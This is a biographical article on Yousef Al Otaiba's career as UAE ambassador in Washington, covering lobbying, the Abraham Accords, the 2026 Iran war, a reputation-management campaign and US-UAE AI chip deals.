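# Yousef Al Otaiba: His Career as UAE Ambassador to the United States and the Rise of AI on His Agenda

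## Education and early career, to 2008

Yousef Al Otaiba has been the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in Washington since July 2008. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates on the Gulf, formed in 1971. Abu Dhabi, the largest, has about 85 per cent of the land and 90 per cent of the oil and gas, according to The Washington Diplomat's *Oil-Rich UAE, Reaching for Stars, Gets Pulled Back Down to Earth* (2010). Its ruler, Mohammed bin Zayed, is also the federation's president, and Otaiba has worked for him since 2000. For most of that time the UAE and the US dealt mainly in arms, counterterrorism and trade, but more recently they have also dealt in artificial intelligence (AI). Abu Dhabi wants to host the data centres that train and run large AI models, and the Abu Dhabi company G42, whose chairman is the president's brother Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is central to its deals with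 US technology firms. These data centres run on advanced AI chips designed by American companies, chiefly Nvidia. The US government controls where the chips may go, partly for fear that they, or the computing power they supply, will reach China. Gulf buyers have therefore depended on export licences, which are Washington's permission to ship a controlled product to a given customer abroad.

### Cairo and Georgetown

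Otaiba was born in Cairo on 19 January 1974, though older biographies give Abu Dhabi as his birthplace. Press coverage from his first years in Washington also overstated his age by a year, if the 1974 date is correct. The National's *Bush welcomes new ambassador to US* gave his age as 35 in July 2008, when he would have been 34.

His father, Mana Al Otaiba, was the UAE's first petroleum minister and a confidant of Sheikh Zayed bin Sultan Al Nahyan, the federation's founding president and the father of Mohammed bin Zayed. According to Fanack's *Yousef al-Otaiba*, Mana Al Otaiba also served a record six times as president of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, which the UAE has since left. The Otaibas are a rich merchant family, close to the ruling family but not part of it. The two families had already been connected for a generation when Yousef went to work for Mohammed bin Zayed.

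He spent his childhood in Egypt with his Egyptian mother and received an American education. He graduated in 1991 from Cairo American College, a school for children up to 18. In the school's *H.E. Yousef Al Otaiba UAE Ambassador to the United States*, he recalls football matches against the French and British schools, the Model United Nations club and occasionally working as a DJ at school dances. His schooling had a lasting effect on his manner. Interviewers in Washington repeatedly remarked that he had no foreign accent, and a US diplomat writing home in 2008 noted his "American demeanor".

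That cable appears in *His Town*, Grim and Ahmed's long 2015 profile for the Huffington Post, which remains one of the fullest accounts of Otaiba's early years. According to the profile, he introduced himself to Frank Wisner, then the US ambassador to Egypt, while still at school. Wisner encouraged him to apply to Georgetown University in Washington, and told Grim and Ahmed that the boy "wanted to prepare himself for the life that lay in front of him." Wisner was speaking as a friend, and by 2015 he chaired the board of the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank that a UAE-based research institute had helped to launch.

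Otaiba studied international relations at Georgetown, but sources disagree on whether he earned a degree. The Washington Diplomat wrote in 2010 that he "got a degree" there, and his official biography said the same for years. In August 2017, The Intercept's *The Sordid Double Life of Washington’s Most Powerful Ambassador* reported that the university registrar's office had told the outlet he never graduated.

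The claim that he held a degree continued to appear for a time after the report. Milken Institute's *His Excellency Yousef Al Otaiba*, a speaker biography that mentions a promotion he received in October 2017, says he obtained a degree in international relations. The official wording has since changed. UAE Embassy's *Yousef Al Otaiba*, the current biography, says he "studied" at Georgetown "after graduating from Cairo American College", a high school, and that sentence does not say he graduated from Georgetown. The National had already used "studied" in 2008, however. UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *H.E. Yousef Al Otaiba, Ambassador of the UAE to the US* lists Georgetown among the places where he was educated and claims no degree. The case against the degree rests on one outlet's account of what the registrar's office told it, which the embassy's current wording no longer contradicts.

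After Georgetown, Otaiba spent about three years in the car business of his family's firm, the Al Otaiba Group. He then returned to Washington as an international fellow at the Industrial College of the Armed Forces, a school within the US National Defense University where senior officers and officials studied how a country finds the money and industry to sustain a war. The fellowship prepared him for a job waiting for him on the immediate staff of Mohammed bin Zayed, then chief of staff of the UAE's armed forces. He started the job when he left the college in 2000.

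### Adviser to Mohammed bin Zayed

Al Otaiba was 26 when he began as a senior adviser. He later became director of international affairs at the crown prince's court. During this period, Mohammed bin Zayed became crown prince of Abu Dhabi and deputy supreme commander of the armed forces. The embassy says Al Otaiba was director for eight years, while the Washington Diplomat and the Milken Institute say seven.

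According to The National, Otaiba was the country's "principal security, anti-terrorism and defence liaison with other governments." The job was important because his employer, Mohammed bin Zayed, ran the UAE's defence policy, including its military relationship with the United States and an arms budget of several billion dollars, which made the country one of the biggest buyers of American weapons. Grim and Ahmed call Otaiba the point of contact for American military and intelligence officers with business in Abu Dhabi. Anthony Zinni, the Marine general who had commanded US forces in the Middle East, was one of the people who took an interest in him. Bret Baier, a Fox News journalist and friend of Otaiba's, told Grim and Ahmed that he was "plugged in with that entire retired military crowd."

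A US embassy cable that WikiLeaks released describes a lunch in Abu Dhabi on 22 April 2006 between Mohammed bin Zayed and Frances Townsend, President George W. Bush's adviser on homeland security and counterterrorism. The cable lists two other Emiratis at the table, Otaiba and Mohammed's brother Abdullah bin Zayed, who was the foreign minister. Otaiba was 32 and held no ministerial or ambassadorial rank.

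The best-known claim about these years concerns Iraq. In January 2007 Bush announced that he would send more than 20,000 additional troops there, in what became known as the surge. Politically, the plan relied on Sunni Arab tribes, above all in Anbar province, turning against al-Qaeda with American backing, a movement known as the Anbar Awakening. The Gulf monarchies were mostly Sunni-ruled and distrusted the Shia-led government in Baghdad, so their support was valuable but not assured.

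In 2015 Grim and Ahmed quoted an unnamed American intelligence operative who had worked with Otaiba in the region. The operative said Otaiba's main contribution was to persuade other Gulf governments to support the political side of the surge, and to "translate" the strategy into terms they could accept. In 2017 Grim, by then at The Intercept, reported that Kristofer Harrison, a former Bush administration official, said Otaiba had been crucial in 2006 and 2007 in talking other countries in the region into backing the surge. Harrison is very probably the unnamed operative, because the second article attributes to him a sentence that the first attributes to the operative, describing Otaiba as the man Mohammed bin Zayed "trusts most on foreign issues".

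Two other people have discussed Otaiba's role, both more loosely. The Intercept reported that Richard Burr, then the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, confirmed it, but in the remarks Grim and Ahmed printed, Burr only called Otaiba "a very active partner" on behalf of the other Gulf countries as well as his own. Richard Mintz, Otaiba's paid representative in Washington, agreed that he had played a part but added that "it wasn't like he was the architect." That leaves one direct witness, and none of the three is quoted naming a government that changed its position. It is reasonable to believe that Otaiba made the American case around the Gulf, since that was his job, but how much difference he made is unknown.

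### The Dubai Ports World affair

While Otaiba was building these contacts, the UAE suffered a public defeat in Washington. Dubai, the second of the seven emirates in wealth and influence, has little oil and depends largely on trade and shipping. In October 2005 its state-owned port operator, Dubai Ports World, offered to buy P&O, a British company that managed ports worldwide. P&O held leases to run major facilities in New York, New Jersey, Philadelphia, Baltimore, New Orleans and Miami, and had smaller operations at 16 other American ports. The leases were a small part of the purchase. The Bush administration reviewed and approved the sale.

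Then Charles Schumer, a Democratic senator from New York, noticed the deal. He and others in Congress argued that letting a company owned by an Arab government run American docks would leave the country more exposed to terrorism. Schumer portrayed the UAE as a sponsor of terrorism. Hillary Clinton, then the other senator from New York, sponsored a bill to bar companies owned by foreign governments from buying into American ports. Grim and Ahmed count at least 70 mentions of the deal on Fox News within two months. Republicans joined in, with congressional elections due that autumn. In *U.A.E’s Reformed Foreign Ministry a Pioneer in the Region* (Al-Qassemi, 2017), the Emirati columnist Sultan Al Qassemi cites one Democratic senator who compared handing the ports to Dubai with handing them to the devil.

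The Emirati side responded with facts about the company. In *What a difference in UAE diplomacy three years later*, Al Qassemi (2009) recalls that the company had kept P&O's management structure and upgraded its screening equipment. Reem al-Hashimi, a young Emirati diplomat, explained this on American television, sometimes several times a day. Otaiba later told the Washington Diplomat that Dubai Ports World operated in 19 countries and had never had a security incident in any of them. These arguments did not change the political opposition to the sale. In February 2006 Bush threatened to veto any bill that blocked it, which would have been the first veto of his presidency.

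The House Appropriations Committee voted 62 to 2 to block the deal, but no bill reached the president's desk. Arabian Business' *Our man in Washington* describes this as a vote by Congress, as does Al Qassemi's 2009 column, which gives the same tally. In March 2006 Dubai Ports World gave way and agreed to transfer its American operations to a US owner. Bush never had to use his veto, though Otaiba has said that Congress had the votes to override it.

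The damage spread beyond the ports. The UAE and the United States were negotiating a free trade agreement at the time, and American diplomats reported in the April 2006 cable that many Emiratis now appeared to doubt its value. Al Qassemi called the affair a "tipping point" for Emirati diplomacy. He admires the foreign ministry, and the Middle East Institute, which published his article, was then receiving large sums from the UAE, as The Intercept's *Gulf Government Gave Secret $20 Million Gift To D.C. Think Tank* (2017) revealed. But the Americans agreed with him about the lesson of the ports. Richard Olson, the US ambassador in Abu Dhabi, wrote of a "need for more engagement and more dialogue" in remarks quoted by The National's *US relations back 'on the right track'*.

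The UAE had cultivated the White House and a few senior officials, as small allies usually do in Washington. It lost despite the administration's approval and the president's veto threat, and Otaiba drew a lesson from the defeat about relying on the White House. "Congress does not know very much about us," he told the Washington Diplomat in 2010. A decade later he told Arabian Business that a relationship with the president and the administration "alone is not enough", and that the embassy's task was to inform as much of America as it could reach.

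Al Qassemi describes the UAE embassy of 2006 as a passive post that handled students, medical patients and routine diplomatic business. Abu Dhabi lacked an envoy who could talk to members of Congress and journalists in familiar terms before a crisis, and whom they would believe to speak for the leadership at home. Otaiba's schooling had prepared him to talk to Americans in this way, and his years working closely with Mohammed bin Zayed gave him credibility as a representative of the leadership. His American contacts were a less obvious qualification, because they were mostly soldiers, intelligence officers and executive branch officials, and the executive branch was the part of Washington that had supported the ports deal.

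Saqr Ghobash became ambassador in March 2006, the month of the company's retreat, and held the post for two years before Otaiba succeeded him. The Intercept states that Otaiba's job was to make sure nothing like the ports affair happened again. The two-year gap makes the link between the affair and his appointment less direct than that, but his work in the interval supports it.

The next quarrel over Gulf money concerned sovereign wealth funds, which Abu Dhabi uses to invest its oil revenue abroad. The worry, similar to the one that had sunk the ports deal, was that a government might use companies it owned in another country for political ends. In September 2007 a US Treasury delegation came to Abu Dhabi to propose a voluntary code of good practice for such funds. According to a US diplomatic cable reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, Otaiba and the managing director of the emirate's largest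 fund responded positively. Early in 2008 Otaiba wrote to the US Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, and to other finance ministries and international institutions, promising that Abu Dhabi "has never and will never use its investments as a foreign policy tool." The economist Rachel Ziemba, who quotes the letter in *Sovereign Funds*, called it an unprecedented public response from such funds.

He also made the argument to American readers in *Our Sovereign Wealth Plans*, a Wall Street Journal article published on 19 March 2008 that presented the funds as patient and responsible investors. That month, on Mohammed bin Zayed's recommendation, the UAE named him its next ambassador to the United States.

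## Ambassador in Washington since 2008: his work and the argument over his influence

Otaiba took up his post on 28 July 2008, four months after the UAE named him. One of his first hires was Amy Little Thomas, who came from the Bush administration's protocol office to be the embassy's chief of protocol. A source on the Washington social scene told Grim and Ahmed that she "opened every door he could possibly need." He was soon working with Congress on the 123 Agreement, which gives the UAE access to American civilian nuclear technology.

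### Iran, Egypt and Yemen

In July 2010 Otaiba spoke at the Aspen Ideas Festival, a public conference in Colorado. The journalist Jeffrey Goldberg asked him on stage whether the United States should strike Iran to stop its nuclear programme. "Absolutely, absolutely," Otaiba said. Goldberg rephrased the question several times, in case he had misspoken, and got the same answer. Iran publicly called on the UAE to remove him, but he kept his job. His friends remember the episode as a low moment. Diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released later showed that Gulf leaders had privately taken the position Otaiba stated in public.

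The Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010, gave him a second cause. He saw the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement that won Egypt's elections in 2012, as a threat to the UAE's future. He had unsuccessfully urged the White House to stand by Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak. After the army overthrew the Brotherhood's Mohammed Morsi in July 2013, Washington delayed several large arms shipments that Egypt had bought. Otaiba pressed for their release so persistently that officials nicknamed him "Sisi's ambassador", after the general who led the coup. The hold lasted until April 2015. American officials also told Grim and Ahmed that he was encouraging doubts in Congress about the nuclear deal with Iran, but President Obama concluded the deal in 2015.

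In March of that year a coalition led by Saudi Arabia, with the UAE as a main partner, went to war in Yemen against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that had seized the capital. The United States helped with arms, intelligence and refuelling. Otaiba became one of the war's leading advocates in Washington and clashed with Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who wanted to end American involvement. The war brought hunger and a cholera epidemic, and in 2017 the Associated Press reported that the UAE ran secret prisons in Yemen where guards tortured detainees. The UAE denied the report.

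### Kushner and the Qatar dispute

Otaiba's relations with the Obama White House had soured by the end of Obama's presidency, and Donald Trump's election gave him a much better connection to the White House. Thomas Barrack, an investor and Trump supporter, introduced him to Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and adviser. Otaiba and Kushner were close by the time Trump went to Riyadh in May 2017 for a summit with Muslim leaders. Since late 2015 Otaiba had also been promoting Mohammed bin Salman, who became Saudi crown prince in June 2017, and Kushner formed a bond with the prince too.

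That same month the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Bahrain cut relations with Qatar and blockaded it. They accused Qatar of financing terrorism, which it denied. Qatar's support for the Brotherhood was behind the charge. The immediate pretext was remarks praising Iran that Qatar's news agency had attributed to the emir. Qatar said hackers had planted the remarks. American intelligence sources told The Washington Post that the UAE was responsible for the hack, which the UAE denied.

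In the year before the blockade, Saudi Arabia and the UAE each spent nearly four times as much as Qatar on lobbying and public relations in Washington, according to a brief by the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy. But when the blockade ended in January 2021, Qatar had not conceded the blockading states' main demands, and the United States still had its large air base there. Otaiba's standing at home did not suffer, and in the autumn of 2017 the UAE promoted him to minister of state while keeping him as ambassador.

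### The Abraham Accords

Otaiba's best-known achievement is his part in the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements in which the UAE and other Arab states established normal relations with Israel. The UAE had never recognised Israel. Since 2002 the Arab League had held that recognition would follow Israeli withdrawal from occupied land and the creation of a Palestinian state.

The Emirati and Israeli embassies in Washington were already on good terms. A US official told Grim and Ahmed in 2015 that Otaiba and Ron Dermer, then Israel's ambassador, agreed "on just about everything" except the Palestinians. Their main common interest was opposing Iran, which an Israeli embassy official said looked less partisan when Arab governments and Israel stood together. Dermer invited Otaiba to Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's 2015 address to Congress on Iran, but Otaiba declined because of political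 sensitivities at home. Through a spokesman, he denied that he and Dermer were personal friends. Another American official doubted the rapprochement, saying that if the two sides were such close friends, they could start with diplomatic recognition.

The opening came five years later from a plan that Otaiba opposed, Trump's peace proposal of January 2020. It would have let Israel annex parts of the West Bank, which Israel has occupied since 1967 and Palestinians want for their state. Netanyahu intended to start annexation in July. On 12 June Otaiba replied with a front-page article addressed to the Israeli public in Yedioth Ahronoth, one of Israel's largest newspapers. No Gulf diplomat had written for an Israeli newspaper before. Otaiba had asked Haim Saban, an Israeli-American businessman, when and where to publish the article, and Saban advised him to have it translated into Hebrew.

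Otaiba wrote enthusiastically in the article that closer ties could bring faster growth, better security and a more stable region, but he told Israelis that they could not expect both normal relations and annexation. Seizing Palestinian land would defy the "international consensus on the Palestinian right to self-determination", he wrote, and would "ignite violence and rouse extremists." Arab governments had condemned annexation many times, but here an Emirati official was telling Israeli voters directly, in Hebrew, what they would lose by it.

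On 2 July he met Avi Berkowitz, Trump's envoy for Middle East negotiations, to discuss how to prevent annexation. On 13 August the governments announced a deal close to the one the article had implied, under which Israel would suspend annexation and the UAE would establish full relations. Otaiba called it "a win for diplomacy and for the region". The UAE and Bahrain signed agreements with Israel at the White House in September, the first Arab states to make such a commitment since Jordan in 1994.

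Most of what is publicly known about those weeks comes from people who took part. Two weeks after the ceremony, Otaiba said he had talked to Kushner, Berkowitz and Miguel Correa, an American brigadier general, more than to anyone else before the agreement, and that it probably would not have happened without them. Correa had earned Emirati trust in 2017 by taking part in an American operation that rescued Emirati soldiers and a member of the royal family after a helicopter crash in Yemen. Otaiba had good reason to flatter the White House, but his account fits the sequence of events. His article set out the trade in public, and the Americans then got Netanyahu to accept it. The decision to recognise Israel was Mohammed bin Zayed's, and he also wanted a common front against Iran.

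Under the deal, Israel only suspended annexation, and Netanyahu told Israelis that it was still an option. Palestinian leaders called the deal a betrayal because the UAE had recognized Israel without getting the Palestinian state that Arab governments had demanded in return. The deal did achieve the narrower aim of Otaiba's article, because the annexation Netanyahu had planned for that summer did not go ahead.

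### The 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Iran fired heavily on the UAE. Otaiba spent the first week of the war in the UAE. On 17 March he wrote to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, an association of companies with interests in both countries. *Letter from Ambassador Al Otaiba to the Business Community* (2026) was meant to reassure investors. He wrote that Iran had launched nearly 2,000 missiles and drones at the UAE and that Emirati defences had stopped more than 93 per cent of the attacks. He added that partners including Disney, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon "have not flinched" and that the UAE's plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States would stay on track.

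Eight days later he addressed American policy directly in *The U.A.E. Stands Up to Iran* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in which he argued that a ceasefire would not be enough. He called for a "conclusive outcome" to the war that dealt with Iran's nuclear capabilities, missiles, drones, allied militias and blockades of shipping, because containing Iran, he wrote, would "simply defer the next crisis." He offered Emirati help in reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the passage out of the Gulf that Iran had blocked.

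His position in 2026 was more complicated than the one he took at Aspen. He wrote that the UAE had not wanted the war, that its diplomats had tried to prevent it until hours before the first strike, and that they had told Iran its attackers could not use Emirati territory or airspace. Iran attacked the UAE anyway, and he now wanted the United States to finish what it had started.

At the end of March, Otaiba told more than 600 business participants in an online briefing that companies which "stuck with us will see stronger commitments", according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Briefs Business Community on U.A.E. Resilience* (2026). The American public was harder to persuade, with 64 per cent of registered voters saying in a New York Times/Siena poll in May that going to war had been the wrong decision. A senior US official had already told Grim and Ahmed in 2015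 that Otaiba often missed the fact that "the American people aren't Washington."

His own government also changed course. In June the UAE agreed to unlock billions of dollars for Iran, according to four sources cited in a Reuters report that called the move a tactical shift (Mills, Rashad and Ghaddar, 2026, *Exclusive-UAE to unlock billions of dollars for Iran, sources say*). By November Anwar Gargash, the president's diplomatic adviser, was saying that the UAE did not want another round of fighting but was "braced for worst" (Ghanem, 2026, *UAE does not want new round of conflict*). Otaiba kept up the message to business. In October he sent the council a second letter, and he called the partnership with the United States "stronger and more determined than ever" (Combs, 2026, *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says*).

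### Charm or money

The Irish Times' *'Little Sparta'* (2026) attributes the UAE's rise in Washington to "cash and charm". Otaiba's admirers emphasize the charm. Matt Spence, who ran Middle East policy at the Pentagon under Obama, told Grim and Ahmed that Otaiba succeeded because he was easy to reach and clearly spoke for his government. An Obama White House aide who often disagreed with him concluded that "the man is good." Senator Richard Burr said he had probably spent more time with Otaiba than with anybody.

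Otaiba also hosted dinners for members of Congress, officials and journalists at his home in Virginia, where the celebrity chef Wolfgang Puck would appear between courses. Some guests later received invitations to the Formula One race in Abu Dhabi. In 2009 the UAE gave $150 million to the children's hospital in Washington. In 2014 Otaiba co-hosted a gala for the hospital that raised more than $10.7 million, some of it from arms manufacturers he had dealt with as Mohammed bin Zayed's adviser. One organiser of such events told Grim and Ahmed that the events are useful for talking to senators and White House aides who are otherwise hard to reach.

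Critics of Otaiba's influence start with the money behind it. In 2013 the UAE spent $14.2 million on lobbying, more than any other foreign government. The Human Rights Foundation (2024), an advocacy group opposed to authoritarian governments, calls the UAE one of the most prominent donors to American think tanks. It also accuses the country of turning several members of a US president's inner circle into "effective Emirati agents". But in the best-known case, a jury in 2022 acquitted Barrack, who had introduced Otaiba to Kushner, of acting as an unregistered agent of the UAE.

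Semafor's *How UAE Ambassador to the US Yousef Al Otaiba won over Washington* (2026) cites the Financial Times's totals for lobbying spending over the past decade: more than $270 million for the UAE, $422 million for Saudi Arabia and $269 million for Qatar. If money alone determined influence, Saudi Arabia would be well ahead of its two Gulf rivals, and Qatar would be level with the UAE. The Financial Times gives Otaiba much of the credit for the UAE's influence and calls his work the "ultimate case study" in how a government can run a publicity campaign in Washington.

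The comparison supports his admirers' case, but it covers only payments to lobbyists, not the hospital, the race weekends or the think tanks, where Otaiba's personal diplomacy and the UAE's money are hardest to separate. His record also suggests that both have limits. He did well when an administration was already inclined to agree with him, as Trump's was on Israel, but he failed to save Mubarak or stop the nuclear deal.

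### What foreign-agent filings show

Most lobbying totals of this kind come from filings under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. The law requires people who do political or public relations work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, unless an exemption applies. They must also file their contracts and report their activities and payments every six months. Political activity covers any attempt to influence American officials, or any section of the public, on US policy or a foreign government's interests, according to a *Supplemental Statement* (2026) from a lobbyist whom the UAE embassy engaged through the law firm Akin Gump.

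Lobbyists must also file the material they distribute. Otaiba's article on Iran appeared on The Wall Street Journal's website at 12:47 pm on 25 March 2026. By 3:33 pm American Defense International, a lobbying firm, had sent the Justice Department a copy, with a notice that it was distributing the article for the embassy. Together, such records give a good picture of the lobbying that the UAE pays for. The Quincy Institute's *The Emirati Lobby in America*, published in 2022, counted 25 organisations registered to work for Emirati clients in 2020 and 2021. They reported 10,765 contacts and received over $64 million.

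The law exempts accredited diplomats, so Otaiba's own calls and dinners do not appear in the filings. Donations to think tanks and hospitals generally do not appear either, nor do many of the jobs that former American officers take in the Gulf. Over seven years, the UAE took on 280 retired members of the US armed forces as contractors or advisers, more than any other country, according to The Washington Post's *U.S. intelligence report says key gulf ally meddled in American politics* (2022).

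A client's name also does not always show who is paying. In October 2017 The Intercept reported, based on Otaiba's leaked emails, that the UAE had in effect paid for Egypt's lobbyists in Washington, the Glover Park Group. Spending totals can also overstate efforts to influence policy, because they include work such as tourism promotion that has little to do with it.

### The emails of 2017

Those emails had begun to reach news organisations in June 2017, just as the Qatar dispute broke out. The senders, who called themselves GlobaLeaks, had taken them from Otaiba's Hotmail account. The New York Times wrote that the leak appeared to benefit Qatar and to come from hackers working for it, but the group denied allegiance to any government. The leakers chose what to release, and their selection was unlikely to favour Otaiba. However, two of the think tanks involved answered The Intercept's questions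 about the messages without disputing that they were real.

The largest sum in them was $20 million, given over 2016 and 2017 to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. The agreement said the money would help the institute hire experts to "counter the more egregious misperceptions about the region" and inform US policymakers. Otaiba arranged the gift. Foreign companies that sell arms to the UAE must also invest in its economy, under obligations known as offsets. Richard Clarke, the institute's chairman, wrote in an email that the money would come from a fund into which these companies could pay cash instead. It then passed through an Abu Dhabi research centre.

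The Emirati official handling the payment worried about how it would look in public. Clarke promised him that there would be no announcement, but advised against hiding the gift and pointed out that it would appear in the institute's tax return. A consultant had approached Otaiba on the institute's behalf in April 2008, before he took up his post, with a target of $50 million. Otaiba replied that the figure was too high.

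The emails are good evidence that Otaiba's funding bought him early sight of research and a hearing from the people who produced it, but weaker evidence that it bought their conclusions. Bilal Saab, a scholar who was about to join the institute from the Atlantic Council, another UAE-funded think tank, sent Otaiba a draft foreword for a report on Iran and asked for his opinion. Saab had written it for the retired general David Petraeus to sign. But when Otaiba complained that a different Atlantic Council paper on Iran was "too painful" to finish, Saab told him that the council had no party line. Ellen Laipson, who wrote the paper, accepted some smaller comments but kept her thesis, according to Barry Pavel, who ran the programme.

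Other messages indicated that the UAE wanted the American air base moved out of Qatar, and that Otaiba had lent $250,000 to Mohamed Fahmy, a school friend and former Al Jazeera journalist who was suing the Qatari-owned network. Egypt had jailed Fahmy for his work for Al Jazeera. *Former Al-Jazeera journalist 'financially linked' to Emirati ambassador, NYT claims*, published by the Qatari-owned New Arab, reports that Fahmy confirmed to The New York Times that he had received the loan.

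Otaiba has said little in public about such reports. The Intercept's article on the Middle East Institute includes no comment from him or the embassy, and he had earlier declined an interview for Grim and Ahmed's profile.

### The Terakeet campaign

Otaiba took steps to make some of the coverage harder to find. The UAE paid Terakeet, a reputation management firm in Syracuse, New York, more than $6 million from 2020 through 2022, according to *When a Reputation Management Firm Took On the Epstein Files* (Draper, 2026). This New York Times investigation is mainly about another client, a lawyer at Goldman Sachs. Draper links the $6 million to work on Otaiba's image, but he also writes that much of Terakeet's work for the UAE is tourism promotion, so it is unclear how much of the money was spent on Otaiba.

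Terakeet aimed to push a 2017 Intercept article about Otaiba's private life off the first page of Google's results. The account manager moved to Washington for more than a year so that he and the ambassador could talk in person without leaving a trail of messages. Terakeet built Otaiba a personal website. In 2020, according to two people with knowledge of the events, it used a false account named Quorum816 to add favourable material to his Wikipedia page. Wikipedia reversed the edits and suspended the account in August 2021.

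The firm's writers also produced several profiles of him, each different enough for Google to list separately, and supplied them to organisations he had ties with, including the Milken Institute, the Special Olympics and Harvard's Kennedy School. The profiles linked to friendly blog posts by Terakeet's staff, which helped them rise in the search rankings. By 2023 the Intercept article had dropped to the second page of results, and by 2026 it was on the fifth for most users. Otaiba confirmed to Draper that Terakeet had worked for the UAE but declined to comment further.

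Online biographies of Otaiba with no named author therefore call for caution, since several that agree may all come from the same firm. The Milken Institute's speaker biography, for example, still credits him with the disputed Georgetown degree. It is not known whether Terakeet wrote that biography, but the article that raised the dispute is the one Terakeet worked to bury. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (2026), which investigates similar paid editing by another company, points out that chatbots and AI search summaries use Wikipedia as a key source, so they can spread such errors further. Signed reporting, diplomatic cables and foreign-agent filings are safer sources for the facts of his career.

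## How technology and AI came onto the agenda, and his case for the partnership

Otaiba was concerned with American technology from the start of his posting, long before he turned to AI. The UAE wanted nuclear reactors, armed drones and stealth fighters from the United States, and each time Washington worried about who else might get the technology. When Otaiba argues for AI chips today, he often cites the nuclear deal.

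### The nuclear agreement

US law requires a 123 Agreement, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel to a country. To get one, the UAE accepted a legally binding ban on enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel on its own soil. Enrichment produces fuel for power stations but can also produce material for a bomb, and reprocessing separates plutonium, which can be used in a bomb too. The UAE also agreed to wider international inspections. American officials came to call the deal the "gold standard" because they wanted other governments to accept the same ban, which most have been unwilling to do.

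Otaiba signed the agreement for the UAE on 21 May 2009 and defended it in Congress that year. Some members objected that Dubai was a transit point for goods bound for Iran, and doubted that nuclear technology would be safe in the UAE. The agreement still took effect in December 2009, and a South Korean consortium later built the UAE's four reactors.

The ban later became a sore point because the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich uranium within limits. Ed Royce, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Otaiba had told him by telephone that the UAE no longer felt bound by its promise not to enrich. The embassy replied that the government had not formally changed its position. The UAE has not built an enrichment plant.

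### Chips, drones and fighter jets

Abu Dhabi entered the chip industry in March 2009, when a state investment company and the American chip designer AMD turned AMD's factories into a new business, GlobalFoundries. The US government had approved the deal, just three years after the ports affair. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, is still the main owner, and the embassy cites GlobalFoundries as an example of Emirati money building American industry. *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (2026), by the embassy's commercial attaché, Jawaher Almheiri, mentions a new $375 million US government award to GlobalFoundries for a quantum chip factory. But GlobalFoundries gave up on making the most advanced chips in 2018, so owning it does not give the UAE the processors that large AI models need.

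For years the United States refused to sell the UAE armed drones, so the UAE bought Chinese ones. The United States belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier governments to limit exports of missiles and large drones. In 2016, according to leaked emails that The Intercept published, Otaiba's embassy paid the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, $250,000 for a study of the regime and its effect on drone exports. The think tank's researchers argued publicly in 2017 that American restraint was sending buyers to China. People who took no Emirati money made the same argument, so it is hard to tell what effect the payment had.

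The UAE got a chance to buy the F-35 stealth fighter after the Abraham Accords. In November 2020 the Trump administration told Congress that it planned to sell the UAE 50 of the jets, along with 18 armed drones and munitions, for about $23 billion. The Biden administration did not cancel the sale, but it wanted safeguards against Chinese spying, especially the removal of equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from the UAE's mobile networks. It feared that the equipment could gather data on the aircraft. In December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks, citing the cost, the technical requirements and limits on how it could use the jets. Three months later Otaiba said that relations with the United States, by then also strained by the war in Ukraine, were going through a "stress test".

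### From an AI minister to a 5-gigawatt campus

By then the UAE had been investing in AI for several years. It appointed Omar Al Olama as minister for AI in 2017 and announced an AI university in 2019. Otaiba calls Al Olama the world's first AI minister, while The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* describes the UAE as "among the first" countries to appoint one.

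In October 2023 the US Commerce Department extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips, which already applied to China, to more than 40 other countries. It chose them partly from Country Group D:4, a list of destinations that raise concerns about missile technology, and the UAE was on that list. Emirati companies now needed American permission to buy Nvidia's best processors.

The Biden administration went further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

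In March 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman, visited Trump in Washington. The White House then announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, more than twice the UAE's annual economic output. Otaiba told business leaders on 25 February 2026 that the investments were on track, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Exports and Investments Surge as U.A.E. Delivers on Promises*.

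Almheiri went further that July and said the programme was ahead of schedule. She also said the embassy had tracked more than 13 new deals worth over $10 billion since late February, as the council reported in *U.A.E. Commercial Attaché Discusses A:5 Designation* (2026). An even pace would require about $140 billion a year, or nearly $60 billion over those five months. The embassy's count may miss a lot of investment, but it does not support her claim.

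The AI Acceleration Partnership followed on 15 May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The two presidents attended the unveiling of a 1-gigawatt data centre, the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42 leads the project with American partners. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for advanced chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

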